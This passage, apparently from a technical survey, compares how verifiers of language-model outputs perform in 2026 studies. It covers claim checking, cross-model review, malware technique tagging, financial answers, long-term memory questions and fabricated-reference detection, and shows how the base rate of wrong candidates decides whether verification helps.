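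The same estimate gives approximate error rates for the verifier. About 5% of the first-pass claims were wrong. The verifier rejected about 39% of these and only about 2% of the rest. Its precision was low even though it rarely rejected correct claims, because correct claims outnumbered wrong ones by about nineteen to one. At that ratio, even a 2% false rejection rate produced more wrong rejections than right ones.

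The verifier in the experiment by Mulakkayala and colleagues had a similar precision, 40%, for a different reason. Human annotators judged about 17% of the claims it checked to be unsupported, and it caught 86% of those. But it also rejected 27% of the rest, so the system edited 83.5% of the answers that the annotators had marked as clean. A better cutoff might help that verifier, while the cardiology verifier would also need to catch far more errors.

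### What a second verifier adds

GPT-5.4 re-judged 906 of the verifier's decisions, covering 300 accepted claims and all 606 rejections, using the same prompt and passages. The two models agreed on 74.2% of these decisions. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.505.

GPT-5.4 confirmed 234 of the 284 real errors and refuted 113 of the 235 claims that the audit classified as verifier mistakes. Requiring both models to reject a claim would therefore roughly halve the wrong rejections but lose 18% of the real errors caught. Rejecting a claim when either model rejects it would catch more errors but also produce more wrong rejections. The next table gives estimates for both rules, based on the published counts.

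| Rule | Claims rejected | Real errors among them | Precision of rejections | Share of all errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini alone | 606 | 284 | 47% | 39% |
| Both models must reject | 383 | 234 | 61% | 32% |
| Either model may reject | about 1,130 | about 430 | 38% | 58% |

The last row is very rough, because GPT-5.4 disputed only 11 of the 300 accepted claims. The internist found that three of those 11 were wrong (27.3%, 95% interval 9.7–56.6%), compared with two of 89 undisputed claims (2.2%, 95% interval 0.6–7.8%). Disputed claims are therefore a sensible place to start a human review, but the twelvefold difference in the paper could easily be much smaller in a larger sample. GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so it may repeat some of its errors when checking them.

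Adding a weak verifier can make results worse. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (Lakshmi Narayanan, Narenkarthik and Naren Kumar, 2026) paired each of three small language models with DeBERTa, an older type of model that compares a claim with one sentence at a time. The system kept a verdict that the evidence supported or contradicted the claim only if both models agreed on it, and otherwise changed the verdict to "not enough evidence".

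On 2,035 scientific and clinical claims, this rule lowered F1, averaged over the three possible verdicts, by 4 to 5.5 points. Depending on the language model, it fixed 11 to 77 wrong verdicts but overrode 133 to 178 correct ones. DeBERTa's own F1 was only 32%, compared with 64–79% for the language models, yet it could overrule them whenever their verdicts differed. Fixed rules can also lower accuracy. The validation rules that Pavlíček and colleagues applied after the model's verdict lowered it by six points on real-world claims.

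### Review by a different model

The cardiology study used two models from one company. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (October 2026) also tests reviewers from other developers, but they review whole documents without cited evidence. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts, all in Korean. In separate sessions, it then planted five errors in each. The reviewers were Claude itself, GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash.

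The experiment had ten review conditions, which varied the reviewer, whether it saw the original request, and whether Claude reviewed in a new conversation. With three runs per document, there were 900 sessions. A program matched each reported problem to the planted errors by location, wording and type.

| Reviewer | True findings | False findings | Share of findings that were true |
|---|---|---|---|
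| Claude, reviewing its own work | 374 | 1,106 | 25% |
| Another model | 771 | 1,988 | 28% |

The totals can't be compared directly, because there were more sessions with other models. The shares are nearly the same, so using a different model did little to reduce false alarms. Both shares are probably too low, since the program counted a real defect as a false finding if nobody had planted it. It could also credit a finding that only pointed to the right line.

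Some false alarms came from gaps in the reviewer's knowledge. A keyword search found 187 such cases among the other models' false findings, and in 136 of them the reviewer objected that a feature or tool didn't exist. A verifier with the relevant page in its prompt should make this mistake less often.

The argument for using a different reviewer is that it catches errors the first one misses. In the main comparison, Claude in a new conversation found 56 of the 150 errors and GPT-5.4 found 64, but only 35 errors were found by both. One review from each model found more errors than two Claude reviews, though not significantly more than two GPT-5.4 reviews.

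Results also varied from run to run here. Claude's three sets of reviews in new conversations found 56, 37 and 29 errors, and the main comparison used the best set. Across all runs, the mixed pairs found 45–57% of the errors, while pairs of Claude reviews found 30–43%.

Which model did better also depended on the kind of document. Claude had the highest F1 on code (40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the original request), while GPT-5.4 did much better on tutorials (42.1% against 24.5%). A second reviewer may therefore be most useful on the kinds of document that the first reviews poorly.

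Asking Claude to look again in the same conversation did not help. Its F1 was 21.7%, compared with 28.6% for one review in a new conversation, and no other condition differed significantly from that review. Repeated checks meant to catch more errors should therefore each start in a new conversation, as the cardiology system does by using a separate call for each claim.

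## Four 2026 systems: how the share of wrong candidates decides the result

The cardiology verifier's rejections were often wrong because most of the claims it checked were correct. Four systems from 2026 cover a much wider range of base rates of wrong candidates. *MEVINCE* (She, Liu and colleagues, 2026) filters lists in which nearly two thirds of the entries are wrong. *FinVerify* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) checks financial answers that are wrong about half the time. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (Chanhnourack, 2026) tests a verifier on a chat system that is already right about 95% of the time. *HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) calculates how reference checkers would perform if 2% of references were fabricated.

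| System | Wrong beforehand | Wrong answers removed or repaired | Right answers lost or spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEVINCE | about 63% | 25 | 3 |
| FinVerify | 53% | 169 | 98 |
| Memory-question verifier | about 5% | 3 of 12 tested | 11 of 58 tested |
| HALLMARK, with Claude Opus 4.7 | 2% (assumed) | 18 per 1,000 references | 151 per 1,000 references |

The FinVerify row counts answers that the system left undecided as removed or lost.

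### Malware reports: many errors, few of them caught

Security companies publish reports on how a piece of malware behaves. Analysts tag these reports with techniques from ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack methods. One technique is changing the Windows registry so that the malware starts whenever the computer does.

MEVINCE assigns these tags automatically. GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, extracts observations from the report and links each one to its source passage. A program looks up techniques that might fit, and GPT-4o accepts or rejects each candidate, or abstains, citing its evidence.

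The verifier that follows is a set of fixed rules, not a language model. It uses the cited evidence records, a label for whether the report says the behaviour happened or only mentions it as background, and a measure of how well the evidence matches the technique. In a report on the Medusa malware, GPT-4o tagged a statement about data theft as "exfiltration over alternative protocol", although the statement named no protocol. The verifier rightly rejected the tag, but for indirect reasons. The lookup had given the technique a low score, and none of the technique's defining concepts matched the evidence.

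The test covered 55 reports with 503 gold tags. Verification shortened the list from 466 tags to 438, a net loss of 25 wrong tags and 3 right ones. Average precision rose from 0.366 to 0.384, recall fell from 0.308 to 0.302, and F1 rose from 0.306 to 0.310.

Only 11% of the dropped tags were right, which is below half of F1, so dropping them raised F1. The gain was tiny because the verifier changed only 6% of the list. The averages imply that about 160 of the 466 tags were right and about 300 were wrong, so the verifier had many errors to remove but caught only about one in twelve.

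Even a perfect verifier would have raised pooled F1 only from about 0.33 to 0.48, because most of the gold tags were missing from the list it would check. The lookup found 329 of the 503 gold tags, and 264 were among the candidates that GPT-4o judged. A simpler system that gave GPT-4o retrieved technique descriptions had higher recall (0.424) but much lower precision (0.191). Verification might have helped more on that noisier list, but She and colleagues did not test this.

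They did check that all 438 final tags had cited evidence that a program could find in the report. About six in ten of these tags still didn't match a gold tag. Some of the unmatched tags may be correct, since the gold tags come from ATT&CK's own references to each report and don't list every behaviour, but finding the cited evidence in the report is still little guarantee that a tag is correct.

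### Financial answers: higher precision, lower F1

FinVerify's hardest test is Agent Finance Reasoning, a collection of 357 answers that agents based on five models wrote about company finances. 190 of the answers are wrong. One agent looked in the wrong table and reported that Walmart's income outside the United States had fallen by 8.9%, when it had risen by 65.6%.

A language model sorted the 190 errors by cause. It attributed 145 to missing, wrong or unsupported evidence and only two to arithmetic or similar accounting slips, so recalculating the agents' sums would catch very few of the errors.

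FinVerify reads the question, the full record of the agent's work, and the tables from the companies' annual reports. Claude Haiku 4.5 extracts the claims and matches them to the tables. Fixed rules then check the reporting period, source, units, arithmetic and choice of formula. FinVerify accepts an answer if every applicable check passes, rejects it if a check proves a violation, and abstains if the evidence is insufficient.

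The two baselines are accepting every answer and using an LLM judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, prompted to accept or reject each one. The judge receives the agent's work but not the annual report tables. F1 is calculated here with the 167 correct answers in the pool as the gold answers.

| | Accept everything | LLM judge | FinVerify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 167 | 155 | 69 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 190 | 120 | 21 |
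| Right answers rejected | 0 | 12 | 65 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 0 | 69 | 135 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1 | 67 |
| Precision | 46.8% | 56.4% | 76.7% |
| Recall | 100% | 93% | 41% |
| F1 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

FinVerify had by far the highest precision and the lowest F1. It withheld 267 answers, of which 98 (37%) were right. F1 fell because that share is above half of the original F1 (32%). The judge accepted far more wrong answers but rejected only 12 right ones.

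The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the judge had less evidence. Guan and colleagues also derived FinVerify's checks from the same 190 errors they tested it on, so its precision may be lower on new questions.

### When losing right answers is worth it

Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *UtilityBench*, give a rule for choosing between answering and abstaining. Suppose a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs L, and withholding an answer costs C. If an answer has probability p of being right, giving it is worth p − (1 − p)L on average, while withholding it is worth −C. Giving the answer is therefore the better choice when

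p ≥ (L − C) / (1 + L)

Under this rule, whether someone should use FinVerify depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do them. Suppose withholding an answer does no harm beyond losing its value (C = 0). The answers that FinVerify accepted were right 77% of the time, so they are worth using as long as the harm from a wrong answer (L) is less than about 3.3 times the value of a right one. The limit falls to just under 1 times that value for the undecided answers, which were right 49% of the time, and to about 0.5 times for the rejected answers, which were right 33% of the time.

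FinVerify therefore suits uses where a wrong answer does between one and about three times as much harm as a right one does good. It does better than the judge once L exceeds 0.87, so it is slightly ahead even when the two errors matter equally. Its F1 score is lower than the judge's because F1 gives more weight to losing a right answer than to removing a wrong one. For an investment decision, where a wrong figure may do far more harm than a missing one, FinVerify is the better filter. If a wrong figure does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a right one does good, even the answers FinVerify accepts need another check.

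The value of abstaining depends on what happens to the undecided cases. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) points out that when a system passes them to someone else, the output of the whole system is what matters. Of FinVerify's 67 undecided answers, 33 are right and 34 are wrong. If a person reviewed them all without mistakes, the list would have 102 right and 21 wrong answers. Precision would rise to 83% and F1 to 0.70, the same as the judge's. The 65 right answers that FinVerify rejected outright would still be lost.

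Language models are often poor at deciding when to abstain. Lei and colleagues tested models on questions they could answer and on questions they should decline, for instance because of a false premise. Switching GPT-5.6 Luna from no reasoning to its high setting raised its accuracy on the answerable questions from 61% to 77%, but it then declined only 63% of the questions it should have declined, down from 79%. FinVerify avoids part of this problem by using fixed rules to decide when to abstain.

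### The same base rate with better evidence

Guan and colleagues also tested FinVerify on four other collections. The shares below leave out candidates without a usable number.

| Collection | Wrong beforehand | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Finance Reasoning | 53% | 46.8% → 76.7% | 0.64 → 0.54 |
| FinanceBench-67 | 33% | 67.2% → 87.9% | 0.80 → 0.74 |
| FinQA | 16% | 83.9% → 89.0% | 0.91 → 0.85 |
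| XBRLFiling | 16% | 83.9% → 99.8% | 0.91 → 0.98 |
| TAT-QA | 9% | 90.9% → 92.1% | 0.95 → 0.92 |

FinQA and XBRLFiling started with the same share of wrong answers and nearly the same F1, but verification lowered F1 on FinQA and raised it on XBRLFiling. On FinQA, FinVerify removed 44 wrong answers but also withheld 86 right ones. On XBRLFiling, it removed 95 wrong answers and withheld 17 right ones, leaving one error among 485 accepted answers.

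The main difference is the evidence. FinVerify has a passage and a table for FinQA, while for XBRLFiling it can read the machine-readable figures that companies filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, along with the companies' own rules for adding them up. One candidate gave Texas Instruments' total current assets as $8,946 million, leaving out $4,804 million of inventory. FinVerify could prove this answer wrong by adding the five items in the company's filed rule, including inventory, to get $13,750 million.

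The LLM judge caught nearly as many errors on XBRLFiling but also rejected 247 of the 501 right answers. It had only an excerpt with the totals removed, so the result is better evidence of the value of the filed data than of how well a language model judges.

### A memory system that was usually right already

An assistant with long-term memory has to answer questions such as "How many different doctors did I visit?" from dozens of past conversations. LongMemEval-S tests this with 500 questions. Chanhnourack's system selects up to 16 conversations per question and gives them to a language model. With Grok 4.6, it got 476 questions right in one run and 474 in another.

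Chanhnourack then added a verifier that had to cite evidence for each draft answer or revise it. The verifier corrected 3 of 12 wrong answers that had seemed fixable. The test contained only wrong answers, so it could not measure how often the verifier would change a correct answer to a wrong one.

The negative control runs the verifier on questions that the system already gets right, to measure how often it makes right answers wrong. Chanhnourack used 60 such questions, 58 of which had been right in both runs. The verifier revised 19 of those 58 answers and made 11 of them wrong. A rule fixed in advance allowed no such losses, so the verifier was never added to the system.

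If these rates held for all 500 questions, the verifier would repair about 6 answers and spoil about 90, and accuracy would fall from 95% to about 78%. This estimate favors the verifier, since the 12 wrong answers had seemed fixable. Random variation in grading can't explain the spoiled answers, because regrading 500 unchanged answers changed only three grades.

A second pass raises accuracy only if it repairs more answers than it spoils, as in Polat and colleagues' formula. Reitich's *Correction and Corruption* (2026) shows that at 95% accuracy, the repair rate has to be more than 19 times the spoiling rate. At that accuracy, a second pass that spoils more than 1 in 19 right answers (5.3%) does harm even if it repairs every wrong one. The memory verifier spoiled 19% of right answers and repaired 25% of wrong ones. At those rates, it would help only a system that starts below about 57% accuracy.

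A published average may not show how many right answers a second pass changes to wrong ones. When GPT-4 reviewed its own answers in Huang and colleagues' test, it ended up with eight fewer right out of 200. Only nine were wrong at the start, so Reitich concludes that the review changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones and corrected between zero and nine. Publishing the outcome for each question would give the exact numbers.

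A small negative control can miss a low rate of spoiled answers. Grok, run at a higher reasoning setting with a different tool setup, spoiled none of the 60 control questions, but in the full test it scored 15 points lower in one run and 9 lower in the other. Chanhnourack estimates that the new version spoiled about 3.4% of right answers. At that rate, a sample of 60 would contain no spoiled answers about 13% of the time. When accuracy is already 95%, a verifier that repairs a quarter of the wrong answers lowers accuracy if it spoils more than 1.3% of the right ones. A control needs about 225 questions to have a 95% chance of showing even one spoiled answer at that 1.3% rate.

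The report comes from the maker of Archivist, the memory product whose retrieval system it tests. Chanhnourack also used all 500 questions during development, so the high scores need independent confirmation. The verifier's failure is more credible because it counts against Chanhnourack's own design, but 12 wrong answers are too few to estimate the repair rate precisely.

Retrying only suspicious answers can still spoil right ones. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a detector flags doubtful answers and the model tries those questions again. Among the flagged answers in a calibration run, retries corrected 16% of the wrong ones and spoiled 76% of the right ones. At those rates, retrying raises accuracy only if more than four fifths of the flagged answers are wrong. On the test questions, the break-even share was 85.9% and the actual share was 87.6%, too small a margin for a significant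 gain. The cardiology system's rewrites did less damage, so only about a quarter of its candidates had to be wrong.

### Fabricated references: why most flags are false alarms

HALLMARK is a set of 2,526 references to scientific papers, some genuine and some with invented or altered details. A checker uses the title, authors, venue and other bibliographic details to flag references as fabricated. It doesn't check what the paper says, so a reference to a genuine paper would pass even if the paper contradicted the sentence citing it. A verifier like AtomCite would still have to compare the claim with the source.

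Just over half of the references in the main test are fabricated, far more than in real papers. The precision formula for accepted answers also applies to flags, with fabricated references in place of correct answers. Suppose a checker catches 90% of fabricated references and wrongly flags 10% of genuine ones. If 500 of 1,000 references are fabricated, it catches 450 and wrongly flags 50, so 90% of its flags are right. If only 20 are fabricated, the same checker catches 18 and wrongly flags 98, so about 16% of its flags are right.

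Kim and colleagues did this calculation for the checkers they tested. The last two columns assume a base rate of 2%.

| Checker | Fabricated references caught | Genuine references flagged | Flags per 1,000 references | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 5% | 59 | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91% | 15% | 169 | 11% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 16% | 176 | 10% |
| GPT-5.1 | 84% | 41% | 420 | 4% |
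| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91% | 70% | 706 | 3% |
| bibtex-updater | 82% | 5% | 66 | 25% |

When the best language models flagged a reference as fabricated, they were right once in every 6 to 10 times. Gemini 2.5 Pro's flags were the most reliable, but it missed half of the fabricated references. Bibtex-updater, a program that looks references up in databases, did better, but Kim and colleagues developed it alongside the test and treat its score as an upper bound.

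The 2% base rate is a guess. An audit of 4,841 papers accepted at the NeurIPS conference found fabricated references in 53 of them, about 1%. A paper usually has dozens of references, so the rate per reference may be far below 2%. At a base rate of 0.5%, only 3% of Claude Opus 4.7's flags would be right.

A single score doesn't show how the false alarm rate varies with the age of the papers or over time. On papers from 2024 and 2025, GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 76% of genuine references, probably because it didn't recognise recent work. The service behind a model can also change. With the same prompt and settings, Claude Opus 4.7 wrongly flagged 7% of genuine references in May 2026 and 15% in September.

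Database lookups help only if the checker treats a missing record carefully. Kim and colleagues compared rules for combining three databases. Flagging a reference when any one of them lacked it caught 84% of the fabricated references but also flagged 73% of the genuine ones. Flagging it only when all three lacked it flagged 5% of the genuine references but caught only 25% of the fabricated ones, since many fabrications alter a detail of a real paper.

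Letting the checker abstain does not always help. When prompted to answer "uncertain" about papers it might not know, GPT-5.1 no longer flagged any genuine recent papers, but it left 94% of the recent references undecided. It worked better to run bibtex-updater first and send only the fifth of the references it was uncertain about to a language model with search tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, this caught 99% of the fabricated references and flagged under 4% of the genuine ones. If 2% of references were fabricated, about a third of all flags would be correct, though this result is also an upper bound because it relies on bibtex-updater.

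Real-world references give similar results. According to The Decoder's *Hallucinated references are passing peer review at top AI conferences*, GPT-5.2 caught about 78% of 467 fabricated references found in published papers but also flagged 1,380 of 2,889 genuine ones. Fabricated references made up 14% of the total, and about a fifth of the model's flags were right. If 2% were fabricated and the error rates stayed the same, about 3% of its flags would be right.

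Whether so many false alarms are acceptable depends on whether a program or a person acts on them. With Claude Opus 4.7, a program that deleted every flagged reference would remove about eight genuine ones for each fabricated one. That makes sense only if leaving in a fabricated reference is more than eight times as bad as deleting a genuine one. If a person checks each flag, a false alarm takes only a few minutes to resolve, and a checker that misses few fabricated references may be the better choice. Kim and colleagues recommend checkers with few false alarms when reviewers are short of time.

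The machine learning conference ICLR received 19,525 valid submissions for 2026. Its automated checker looked up their references in several databases and on the web. ICLR (2026) called the false alarm rate "significant". For example, the checker would flag a genuine paper if the submitting authors had translated its foreign-language title into English. At least three people therefore reviewed each submission with flagged references before the conference rejected any, and authors could appeal.
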